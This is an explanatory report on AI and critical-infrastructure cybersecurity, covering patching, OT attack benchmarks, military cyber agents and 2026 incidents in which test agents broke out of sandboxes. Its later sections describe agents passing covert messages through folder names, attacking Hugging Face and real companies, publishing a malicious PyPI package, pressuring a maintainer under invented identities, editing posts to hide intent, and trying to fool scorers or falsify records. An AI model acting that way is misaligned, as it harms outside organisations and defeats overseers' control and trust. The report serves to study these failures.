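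Reviewing AI-written patches takes time, but it is worthwhile because the patches can introduce new flaws, as the security companies 1Password and Veracode have shown, according to The Hacker News. Anthropic's public dashboard tracks what happens to the flaws the company finds in open-source software. Openwall (2026), a site for security specialists, recorded some of the early figures in May, and Cornelißen gives the November figures.

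| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Found by AI | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

The share of reported flaws with a patch has doubled, but seven in eight still have none. Some of the reports are recent, but Anthropic also said in May that maintainers were overloaded and that some had asked it to slow down. Maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw that Mythos had found. Companies that fix their own code move faster because they don't have to wait for volunteers. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's Claude Security product used a public model to patch more than 2,100 flaws.

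VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a lower count, with only 217 flaws fixed, 15 of them since September. These numbers come from the status column of Anthropic's public ledger, which lags behind. The dashboard is a better guide to how many flaws maintainers have fixed, because it also counts patches by maintainers who never replied to Anthropic. Its total rose from 421 in September to 629 in November. VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, is still right that discovery has far outpaced repair.

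### Why patches reach OT slowly

A patch for an open-source library protects a substation only after the manufacturer of the substation's controllers includes it in an update and the utility installs that update. Physical systems are harder to patch than office computers because operators usually can't easily take them offline, the equipment is old, and its vendor controls the software, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Operational technology providers are feeling 'annoyance' at exclusion from Anthropic's Mythos rollout*. A water plant, for example, has to keep treating water. Dragos, a company that specialises in operational technology (OT) security, adds that OT software stays in service much longer than office software, so an unpatched flaw can remain useful to an attacker for years.

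The usual rules for publishing software flaws suit offices better than utilities. By convention, researchers publish the details about 45 days after a patch becomes available, to give users time to install it. A utility that installs patches only at its yearly shutdown would wait six months on average, so attackers would know about the flaw for about four and a half months before the utility fixed it. Finding more flaws could therefore make some plants less safe for a while, particularly if attackers use AI to turn published details into working attacks. Anthropic itself warns of new risks while AI finds flaws faster than people patch them.

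Utilities also have good reason to be careful, because a bad patch can stop a plant. For example, a patch might slow a controller slightly, so that it misses a signal from a pressure sensor and shuts off a pump. Security software carries the same risk. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers. An operator has to weigh an attack that may never come against a failure the patch could cause today, so it is often sensible to wait until the patch has been tested on spare equipment, even if it fixes a serious flaw.

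Suppliers of operational technology (OT) complained that Anthropic had left them out of the first Glasswing group, which favoured technology and finance companies, according to four people who knew about private meetings and spoke to Nextgov/FCW. One said that whoever chose the first members "weren't thinking in those terms". The complaint had merit, because hackers backed by Iran had recently disrupted control systems in several US infrastructure sectors by attacking equipment made by Rockwell Automation. Fixing an operating system protects any plant that uses it, but the supplier has to patch flaws in the controller's own software.

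Anthropic has since done a lot to answer the complaint. The June expansion brought in power and water organisations, and on 8 October the company launched the Critical Infrastructure Defense Program. According to *Introducing the Anthropic Cyber Mission* (Anthropic, 2026), the programme provides the company's most capable models, on-site engineers and threat research to the companies that protect OT. The 11 founding partners include Rockwell Automation, Hitachi, Dragos and CrowdStrike, and several were already using Claude to fix flaws, according to *Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure* (Sabin, 2026). Sabin adds that it is unclear how they will test and install fixes without disrupting the utilities. Better access to models produces more patches, but plants still have limited hours in which they can safely shut down to install them.

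OpenAI's programme for utilities, Daybreak for Frontline Defenders, began on 3 September. The company committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and technical support, which it wants defenders to use within six months. Groups with small security budgets, such as water and electricity operators, local governments and community banks, get priority. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* points out that the $1 billion is credit for OpenAI's own products. Anthropic has a similar scheme that offers state and local governments $15 million in credits, with up to $100,000 for each smaller government, according to StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program*.

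Credits cannot replace engineers who know which pumps must keep running. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* notes that many utilities also need more staff who understand how to protect physical systems. OpenAI is trying to help with a pilot that trains state and local defenders, including those at water systems, to check findings and coordinate repairs.

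Some evidence suggests that utilities can use this help without shutting down. After attacks on US water systems earlier in 2026, OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities technical assistance and up to $1 million in free credits. Their teams reviewed code and settings, developed patches and confirmed that the fixes worked while the water kept running. OpenAI does not say how many utilities took part, or whether they patched the controllers that run pumps or only ordinary computers, which are much easier to update.

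### Detecting intrusions and responding to them

An AI that watches for intruders can work from copies of network traffic and login records. It doesn't need permission to change anything, so a false alarm mainly wastes an analyst's time. The tasks OpenAI offers to utilities include analyzing suspicious activity. At a bank in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's Mythos model helped detect and prevent a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after an attacker broke into a customer's email and made fake phone calls. Anthropic does not say whether the model stopped the payment itself or warned an employee who did.

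The US Army is planning a pilot called Project Griffin, or the Intelligent Response and Orchestration Node, in which AI agents would analyse data from its network sensors and carry out defensive actions by themselves. SC Media's *Army seeks AI agents for cyber defense amid evolving threats* (2026) reports that the agents could patch vulnerabilities and adjust firewalls, which control what traffic may enter or leave a network. Even patching would add exposure, because it requires lasting permission to change the Army's computers. The Army wants this autonomy because some attacks move too fast for human analysts. In August 2026 the project was still at the procurement stage, with companies' first proposals due by the 27th, so it shows what the Army wants but not how well such agents work.

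Griffin would be a standing defensive agent with a human on the loop. The Army requires an automated record of what the agents do, a master kill switch and an undo function. It also wants a zero-trust design, in which the network checks every request, even one from inside. These controls would help in different ways:

- The record would let people work out afterwards what an agent did and why a service failed. It would not prevent the failure, and people can rely on it only if the agents cannot alter it.
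- The kill switch would stop further actions, but someone has to realise that something is wrong before using it.
- The undo function could restore a firewall rule in seconds. It could not recover a message that the rule had blocked at a critical moment, and a patch that had stopped a machine from starting might also have cut off the connection needed to remove it.

The AI in RAND's CyberChain Reaction scenario deliberately locked out its administrators, but an agent that controls firewalls could also do this by accident. If it mistook an administrator's remote session for an attack and blocked the session, the administrator might lose the connection to the kill switch. The switch therefore needs a separate path that the agent cannot change.

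Utilities have published much less about automated response. The tasks OpenAI lists for them go no further than developing and testing fixes, and in its account of the water systems, the utilities' own teams did the work with AI. Anthropic mentions automated "threat detection and response" as a possible use of models like Mythos, but does not name a utility that uses one this way. The lack of published examples is only weak evidence that no utility does, because utilities have little reason to tell attackers how their defences react. Ordinary security software has also blocked connections and quarantined files automatically for years, so an operator could give a newer AI the same powers without considering it a major change.

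### How much safer are the networks?

Finding a flaw prevents an attack only if the flaw is real, an attacker would have used it, the utility installs the fix in time, and the attacker has no other way in. Because of the last condition, early fixes prevent disproportionately few break-ins. Suppose a network has 20 flaws, any one of which would let an attacker in, and an attacker has a 10 percent chance of finding and exploiting each. The chance of a break-in is then 88 percent. Fixing ten of the flaws lowers it to 65 percent, so repairing half the flaws prevents only about a quarter of the break-ins. Fixing 15 lowers it to 41 percent.

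VulnCheck traced the discovery of 442 publicly catalogued software flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two of them. Garrity takes this as a sign that Anthropic overstated the danger. The count could be low because attackers had little use for most of these flaws, or because people fixed them before attackers got to them, as the project intends. It also leaves out the flaws that Glasswing partners fixed quietly in their own products, which may be the ones that matter most to utilities. The count is therefore weak evidence of how many attacks the project has prevented. Anthropic concedes that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

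An AI that only reads code and suggests fixes adds so little to the chance of losing control that even a small benefit can justify it. Its main drawbacks are the time people spend checking reports and the occasional patch that stops a plant. Griffin's agents would have to prevent more harm to be worthwhile.

AI could also check and install patches, since there are too few people to do it. This may be reasonable in an office network, where a bad patch usually causes a few hours of lost work. At a power or water plant, it would remove the person who knows when the equipment can safely stop. AI could instead do more of the testing there, on a simulated plant or spare equipment, and leave the final installation to an engineer. The few available engineers would then work where their knowledge matters most, and the AI would not need a connection to the running plant.

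## Do defensive cyber capabilities also serve attackers?

AI that finds software flaws is dual-use, meaning useful for both defence and attack, because defenders and attackers look for flaws in much the same way. Both have to learn how the software behaves, notice where it goes wrong and confirm that the fault is real, often by writing a small program that triggers it. Their work differs only after that, when defenders write a patch and get people to install it, or attackers turn the flaw into a reliable way to break in.

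Over two weeks, staff at AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, used several leading models to look for configuration mistakes in a test version of their research platform. They found and fixed one that would have let an intruder impersonate other users. An intruder with the same models and the same view of the platform could have found it too.

Developers can't easily limit this skill to defense. A model that refused every request to break into a system would also refuse a utility's own testers, who make the same requests. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, accepts in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that many cyber capabilities are "inherently dual-use" and that companies must weigh the benefits to defenders when they manage the risks.

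A developer that releases a better model may give attackers an ability they didn't have, but a utility that starts using a model already on sale gives them almost nothing. Attackers can use that model against the utility even if it doesn't adopt it. Stronger AI therefore raises the expected losses from attacks even at utilities that use no AI, which makes good defences more valuable.

### What favours each side

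In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) found no single answer to whether AI favors attackers or defenders. He collected nine published arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do, then considered how AI would change each one. He did the same for 48 claims about the nature of cyber conflict and identified 44 effects he expects AI to have.

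His policy brief on the same study, *Anticipating AI’s Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), explains why. If AI made all cyber work much cheaper, defenders would save more money than attackers because they spend more, but attackers could afford more attacks. Those attacks might steal more data while shutting down fewer critical systems. Whether this is a gain for defence depends on whether one measures money, stolen data or shutdowns. Lohn calls his assessments preliminary and did not test the arguments, so the study is more useful as a list of relevant factors than as a forecast.

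Defenders' main advantage is that they control the system. A manufacturer has the source code of its controllers, while an attacker often has only the compiled program, which is harder to understand. AI is narrowing that gap by making compiled programs faster to analyze. But a utility still has authority over its own network, which an attacker lacks. It can slow down suspicious connections, require a person to confirm dangerous commands, or remove a connection. It can also run powerful AI on large servers, whereas an intruder who wants to stay hidden may have to use a small model or send very little data out.

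Attackers choose the target, the time and the goal, and a failed attack usually does them little harm. Defenders have to be more careful, because a faulty patch can cause the outage it was supposed to prevent. Attackers also benefit from every month that a utility waits to install a fix. Lohn therefore wants funders, benchmarks and news coverage to reward AI developers for reliability on simple defensive tasks rather than for novelty. He also calls for more funding for ways to patch systems without switching them off.

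In a well-designed plant, an intruder has to get through several barriers, so finding one flaw is not enough. The common claim that an attacker needs only one flaw while a defender has to fix them all is much closer to the truth for a whole country. Suppose good defences leave an attacker with only a 2 percent chance of getting into any one utility. An attacker who tries 50 utilities still has a 64 percent chance of getting into at least one, and AI makes it easier to attempt many break-ins. Even a country that protects every utility well should therefore expect some to succeed, and has to limit how much damage each can do.

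This is why Lohn warns against AI components that gather too much information or control. An AI with access to all of a plant's controls might be the most capable defender, but it would also be an unusually attractive target. A hostile takeover of a standing defensive agent is therefore another possible cause of control failure, besides malfunction and misalignment.

Lohn also recommends keeping manual controls and staff who know how to use them. People are good at improvising when digital systems fail, though they also make mistakes and fall for tricks, so replacing them can remove a weakness.

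### AI's skill against power and water systems

AI's ability to attack industrial systems improved quickly during 2026. AISI tests models on two simulated networks, one with a 32-step attack on a company and the other with a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. The most recent models completed only 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven industrial steps on average. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May, a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed the whole industrial attack in three of ten attempts and the company attack in six of ten.

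Both tests start with the attacker already inside a network that nobody is defending. They show that a model can carry out a long attack by itself, but not how often it would get past a utility's barriers or go unnoticed by its staff.

*CritBench* (Keppler, Gstür and Hagenmeyer, 2026) tested five models on 81 tasks involving substations: 30 involved reading configuration files, 30 analysing recorded network traffic and 21 interacting with software that imitates a substation's devices. Some of those 21 required the model to open a circuit breaker or change a safety setting. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 did best, solving 86.4 percent of the 81 tasks.

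The models did much worse on the live devices than on the files unless they had software tools designed for substation equipment. With those tools, GPT-5.1's success rate on the live tasks rose from 60 to 98 percent, and that of Qwen3.5, a model anyone can download, rose from 26 to 82 percent. An attacker may therefore not need a better model, because a specialist could write the tools once and share them. Keppler and colleagues made their framework open source, which helps other researchers check the results but could also help attackers.

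Tests with physical equipment give mixed evidence. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) describes how the consulting company Booz Allen reported in October that AI agents had met every objective in eight scenarios in its isolated laboratory. Starting from a breach at the edge of the network, the agents reached the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. An alert control-room operator might be able to respond in that time, but an engineer who had to drive to the substation probably couldn't.

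In another test, published in September, researchers used AI to attack a real industrial controller. Claude Opus 4.6 took eight hours to get its own code running on the device, and the researchers had to redirect it several times when its approach wasn't working, according to Cybersecurity Dive. It then tried to improve the attack and left the controller unusable. The last stage cost more than $500, and the researchers thought the cost, difficulty and expertise required would make easier attacks more appealing for now, according to TechRadar's *AI is getting closer to being able to exploit OT*. The cost would probably not deter a government, and stronger models already exist, so the need for expertise is the more important limit.

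Mistakes like the ruined controller also matter less to an attacker. Someone who wanted to stop a pump might be satisfied with a dead controller, but a utility that made the same mistake while testing its own equipment would have an outage.

The security company Frenos gave ten AI models information about industrial targets and asked them to plan attacks, but not to carry them out. The models made 2,520 attempts at a complete plan. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that three models succeeded about 90 percent of the time, while three others that Frenos also considered among the most advanced succeeded only 18 to 32 percent of the time. The best model that anyone could download succeeded 36 percent of the time. Frenos did not name the models, so nobody else can check why the advanced ones differed so much. A good plan can still fail in practice,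 although industrial equipment is sensitive enough that even a failed attack may disrupt it.

### What attackers have done with AI

In January 2026, an attacker who was breaking into Mexican government organisations entered the office network of a water and drainage utility serving Monterrey. Gambit Security later recovered the attacker's files and asked Dragos to help analyse them. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* is based on more than 350 of these files, most of them malicious programs that AI had written.

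The attacker used two commercial AI products. Anthropic's Claude planned the intrusion and did most of the technical work, while OpenAI's GPT models processed the stolen data and wrote up the results in Spanish. One 17,000-line program written by Claude used only publicly known methods, but Claude kept improving it during the attack, doing in hours what would normally have taken days or weeks.

The attacker had shown no interest in the utility's industrial systems. While exploring the office network, Claude noticed a server that connected that network to the industrial systems, judged it to be a valuable target and tried to log in. The attempts failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker breached the industrial systems.

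The intrusion is good evidence that AI can point an attacker towards OT, but not that AI can disrupt a water supply. Dragos concluded that the models contributed no new methods for attacking industrial equipment. It sells OT monitoring, so it has a commercial interest in advising utilities to buy more of it. Its report that it has not seen autonomous AI attacks disrupt infrastructure is more credible because playing down the threat goes against that interest.

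In August, US officials warned that hackers were using an AI-generated script against a device common in water systems, according to *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026). The device had played a key part in a series of attacks on American water utilities that affected water pressure in some towns. Cybersecurity Dive reports that suspected Iran-linked hackers targeted utilities in 12 states, changed passwords and left some operators temporarily unable to monitor their systems. Some utilities had to suspend water service briefly or deal with sewage floods. Public reports do not show how much of this the hackers could have done without AI. Experts told Sabin that AI mainly reduces the time and knowledge an attacker needs to exploit existing weaknesses.

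Many of these weaknesses are not software flaws. Since at least March, a group that US agencies believe is affiliated with Iran has been using manufacturers' own software to attack internet-accessible controllers, according to Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026). Even the best flaw-finding AI would not stop this, because the group doesn't need a flaw. A utility could stop much of it by disconnecting its controllers from the internet, which takes some staff time but no AI.

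Exposed plants often escape serious damage because intruders don't know which changes would cause it. AI can supply some of that knowledge. The same help would be valuable to a small utility without a security specialist, but the utility has to secure every controller because an attacker can look for one it missed.

### Giving defenders access first

Anthropic gave Mythos to selected organisations through Project Glasswing so that they could fix flaws before attackers had an equally capable model. The value of this head start depends on how soon other models catch up. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are four to seven months behind closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025.

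The comparison gives only a rough idea of how long an open-weight rival to Mythos would take to appear, because it used closed models from before Mythos. Whether a model is closed or open-weight matters because the developer of a closed model can monitor its use, ban an attacker or withdraw the model, but people who have downloaded an open-weight model can remove its safeguards and keep using it indefinitely.

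A lead of four to seven months helps a software company that can patch its products in weeks much more than it helps a plant that installs updates only during a yearly shutdown. If such shutdowns are spread evenly over the year and a patch is ready on the first day, 33 percent of plants could install it within four months and 58 percent within seven. The others would still have the flaw when attackers caught up. Early access therefore helps infrastructure more if the companies that make controllers are among the first to get it. Those companies were not among the first when Glasswing began, and suppliers complained about this to Nextgov/FCW.

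Keeping a model restricted is also difficult. A worker at one of Anthropic's contractors gained unauthorised access to Mythos and shared it with colleagues, according to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, citing Bloomberg. The group worked out where Anthropic hosted the model, partly from information hackers had stolen from another company. To avoid Anthropic's notice, the group reportedly made no cybersecurity requests and used Mythos for simple tasks such as making websites.

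The restriction failed at its basic purpose of keeping unapproved people out. There is no public evidence that anyone used this access for an attack, but that was the group's choice rather than a result of Anthropic's controls. The group was using Anthropic's service and apparently did not have its own copy of the model, so Anthropic could cut off its access, which would have been impossible with a stolen copy. Expanding the programme lets more partners fix flaws, but the incident shows that it also adds employees and contractors through whom unapproved people might get access.

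Another objection is that restriction lets a private company decide who gets the best defences. This conflicts with Buterin's aim of spreading protection widely, and small utilities are less likely than banks to be chosen. Supporters of restriction can answer that immediate release would do more for attackers than for defenders, because attackers can act on a new flaw the same day, while a utility has to wait for a patch and a safe time to install it.

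Restricting a new model also doesn't stop attackers from using models already on sale, including those used against the Mexican utility. Restriction is worthwhile when the new model is much better than these, mainly because a developer can lift the restriction later but can't recall a model once its weights are public. If the new model is only modestly better, it helps attackers less, so there is less reason to make utilities wait for it.

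### State-built cyber agents

So far, people have chosen the targets of most AI-assisted attacks. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, worry about agents that would plan and carry out attacks for a government on their own. They think these agents could lead to a loss of control that both AI safety researchers and military ethicists have neglected. The safety researchers have concentrated on superintelligent AI, and the ethicists on physical weapons such as armed drones.

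A drone that escapes its operators soon runs out of fuel and ammunition, so Dubber and Lazar compare it to an industrial accident. Software needs neither. An agent could copy itself across many networks, or divide itself between machines and replace any part that defenders removed. Defenders would have to find every copy, and might never be sure they had.

Governments also have reason to build such agents to attack power, fuel and water systems, because threatening these services puts pressure on an enemy. A small country might want an agent that would retaliate automatically if an attack destroyed its leadership. Dubber and Lazar expect competition to push governments into using agents before testing them properly. In 2025 they knew of no public evidence that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous agent, but they argued that AI tools could already carry out nearly every stage of an attack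 and that the main remaining work was to combine them.

They consider three objections. Autonomous agents might be too fragile to work without people, but the WannaCry and NotPetya worms caused more than $14 billion in damage in 2017 even though they could not adapt. Defenders might notice an agent copying itself, since AI models are very large files, but past intruders have moved hundreds of gigabytes without being detected promptly. Governments might agree to ban such agents, but they could not easily verify that others were complying.

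The reply about size is the least convincing. A large model file only has to be stolen once, but running a powerful model takes expensive chips and a lot of electricity for as long as the agent operates. While WannaCry could run on an ordinary office computer, an escaped agent would need access to suitable data centres, whose owners might notice the missing capacity or the bill. Dubber and Lazar suggest that the agent could keep the full model on idle, powerful machines and leave only small programs elsewhere. That would make the agent harder to find but also give defenders fewer places to search. They acknowledge that running a model across distant machines is slow and difficult, and expect engineers to solve this within a few years.

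A separate 2026 forecast predicts that highly autonomous cyber agents will arrive between roughly 2028 and 2030. These agents could attack well-defended networks for weeks or months without continuous human supervision. The forecast extrapolates from past trends, in which the length of tasks AI could complete doubled every seven months in software and every eight months in cybersecurity.

Newer estimates show faster growth. AISI calculated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks that AI can complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. The research firm Lyptus found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Counting from the start of 2026, a doubling time of 4.7 months instead of eight would move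 the forecast to between early 2027 and late 2028. But AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six of its tasks take eight hours or more. Nobody knows whether the trend holds for an attack that lasts weeks against people trying to stop it.

In both the forecast and Dubber and Lazar's argument, dangerous agents need not be superintelligent, but the two differ on how easily an agent could survive alone. The forecast treats loss of control as unlikely with early agents, because an escaped agent would have to obtain computing power and money, avoid shutdown and keep pursuing its own aims. These obstacles are a good reason to doubt that an ordinary cyber agent would become a lasting threat by accident. They are less reassuring about a military agent, because a government might deliberately build one that hides, copies itself and survives the loss of its operators. Those features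 would make it a better weapon but also much harder to recall.

Dubber and Lazar point out that researchers are working on defensive AI that keeps moving so that attackers cannot disable it. If such a system malfunctioned, its own operators might also struggle to disable it.

Dubber and Lazar nonetheless recommend more defensive AI, and efforts to stop cyber agents from spreading to criminals and other groups. They want AI that detects unusual behaviour in infrastructure networks, and research into how to disable a hostile agent. Detection tools would add little exposure, but tools that disable other software would need much more authority, and a false alarm could make them shut down something a plant depends on.

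Dubber and Lazar's other recommendations do not depend on AI. Utilities would divide their networks into separate parts, keep manual controls that work when the digital ones fail, and maintain non-digital backups such as paper records and manual signalling. These measures would limit damage whatever its source, as would the backup systems that participants in the Robot Insurgency exercise wanted. Dubber and Lazar note that security experts have recommended many of them for years, but that utilities often haven't adopted them because of the cost or because they trust their existing defences.

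## What did AI models do when cyber tests reached real systems?

Developers commonly measure how well an AI model can attack computers with an exercise called capture the flag, in which the model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a piece of secret data, the flag. Testers usually switch off the filters that stop customers from using the model for hacking, because they want to know what it could do without them. In 2026, models from four developers went beyond such tests and attacked unrelated computers. These incidents are the closest evidence that exists on whether a model capable of cyberattacks keeps to its task when its instructions or environment are faulty.

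### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never meant to release on a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent received a known flaw in a piece of software and had to write a program that exploited it. The agents had no direct internet connection and could install software only through Artifactory, a service on OpenAI's network.

Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI found that no model has ever solved 198 of the 898, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other were among those 198. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they discovered that they could leave messages in the names of Artifactory's folders. They then used a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates in *Brief independent investigation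 of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI (2026) said at first that the models were trying to steal the test's solutions. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could fool it. The agents had already worked out how to produce the flags, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. Hundreds of agents attacked another company to get around this check, which OpenAI had apparently never built.

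Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own code on 41 of the server processes that handle Hugging Face's datasets. They gained administrator-level access to a group of its computers, downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private data. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day, a week after the intrusion ended. It told the public on 21 July.

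OpenAI had earlier warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the network, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 4 July, the agents used Artifactory so heavily that it stopped working. OpenAI took it offline, blocked the flaws it had found and restarted the tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents had a new message board and had reached the internet again.

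OpenAI attributes the outage to the volume of activity, not to an attempt to shut Artifactory down. This is relevant to infrastructure because an agent can stop a service that others depend on without trying to. Recovery also took more than switching the agents off, because on 19 July agents running a different model found keys that earlier agents had left in Artifactory's storage and used them to regain administrator access.

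### Claude models on the open internet

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, describes three cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. Anthropic found a fourth case in August and disclosed it in September.

All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises built by the same outside company, Irregular. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. The instructions did not list which systems were off limits.

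- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target in January by causing an address conflict. It tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the test software prevented this, and seven more attempts also failed. It then broke into an unrelated organisation's machine, collected passwords and read one person's private information.
- Claude Opus 4.7 could not capture its flag and found a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. In four separate runs, it attacked the company. In the most aggressive run, it downloaded users' details and deleted an account.
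- An unreleased research model lost its target when the machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. It scanned about 9,000 other targets, broke into one company's system and stopped after recognising that the company was real.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. It had first looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, which it needed to open an email account. Fifteen systems installed the package before PyPI removed it within an hour, and a password leaked by one of them let the model into a security company's database.

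Anthropic found the first three incidents within a day of starting its review, but the earliest dated from April. The fourth had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic had reached two of the affected organisations by 30 July, and neither had detected anything.

In the first three incidents, the models used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. This supports the argument that hardening protects against misbehaving AI as well as human attackers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were harder to stop with ordinary precautions because they also found previously unknown flaws.

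### The AI Security Institute's tests

AISI gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a capable human attacker. It also had the developers' cyber filters switched off. Between 25 and 28 July, some of the agents targeted people outside the test.

Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35. UK AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5, and traces most of them to a sustained effort by one agent.

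That agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several online identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the change. Another agent left instructions and accounts on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and later agents found and used them.

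AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but said the margin was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier. On the morning of 28 July, its general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour, much faster than in the other cases, but the activity had begun three days earlier and there was no live monitoring of the test itself.

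Some of AISI's prompts were also faulty, which led agents to conclude wrongly that they could not solve the exercise within its rules. But agents broke the rules even in some runs where they had the information they needed. A seemingly impossible task therefore makes this behaviour more likely but does not fully explain it.

Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN covered the Meta case in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026). The Google case involved three companies, according to *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (The Indian Express, September 2026).

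### Why the models went too far

Anthropic first described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It had told the models that they were in a simulation, so they had some reason to treat everything they found as part of the exercise. By September, it had revised this view and blamed two forms of misalignment as well as the misconfiguration that made the incidents possible. One was recklessness, in which a model keeps trying to complete its task even when this could cause harm. The other was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing.

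Early in its run, Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing a package on the real PyPI would be an attack and "NOT okay", then decided that the internet it could see was probably simulated. Anthropic later showed the evidence from the run, one piece at a time, to fresh copies of the model. The copies judged that 79 percent of it came from real systems, while the original model had said so about only 1 percent during the incident.

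Anthropic replayed the moment when Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan and added clearer signs that the network was real. The share of replays in which the model said the network might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but it went ahead about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that the system was on the public internet reliably stopped it from uploading the package by its original route.

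Reminders also lost their effect quickly. Anthropic reminded the model to touch only the systems named in its task. The model stopped at once in 90 percent of replays when the reminder was the latest message, but in only 40 percent when the model had taken three steps since the reminder. An operator who states a rule at the start of a long job cannot rely on the model to follow it hours later.

Opus 4.7 instead recognised that the company was real but wrongly assumed that it had permission to attack. A note from the operator prohibiting access stopped it in every replay. When Anthropic gave the research model an approved way to report that the task had become impossible, the model always used it within four steps of finding that its target was gone.

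OpenAI blames impossible tasks, the models' persistence and messages from other agents. It also found that training had sometimes rewarded cheating. In one training task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the site had no way to do this. The agent gained full control of its machine, changed the time and received a reward. This kind of probing became more common during at least one training run that contributed to the research model.

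METR found that agents joined the attack on Hugging Face while recognising that it was outside their task, so false beliefs cannot explain that attack. They may not fully explain Mythos 5's behaviour either. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the AISI exercise in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other developers, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

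Anthropic found no sign in its four incidents that a model had a goal beyond its assigned task or tried to hide its actions. The lack of other goals is only partly reassuring, since the AI in the CyberChain Reaction scenario also does great harm while pursuing its assigned task. The other cases did show signs of concealment. Besides the edited posts in AISI's test, OpenAI's agents looked for ways to falsify the records of their work, and METR found small falsifications in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated.

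### Do newer models behave better?

Anthropic tested eight of its models in simulations of these situations. In one, the only way to capture the flag was to go outside the permitted systems. In the other, the model had ordinary software or data work that it could not finish without probing its sandbox or breaking out of it.

| Claude model | Took a severely harmful action in the faulty exercise | Tried to leave its sandbox |
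|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5 on both tests. But the older Opus 4.6 and 4.7 took severely harmful actions less often than either newer model. Mythos 5 looks unusually bad on that test, and the results don't show steady improvement from older to newer models. The sandbox results are better evidence that newer models have improved. None of these rates predicts behaviour in ordinary use, because the automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour.

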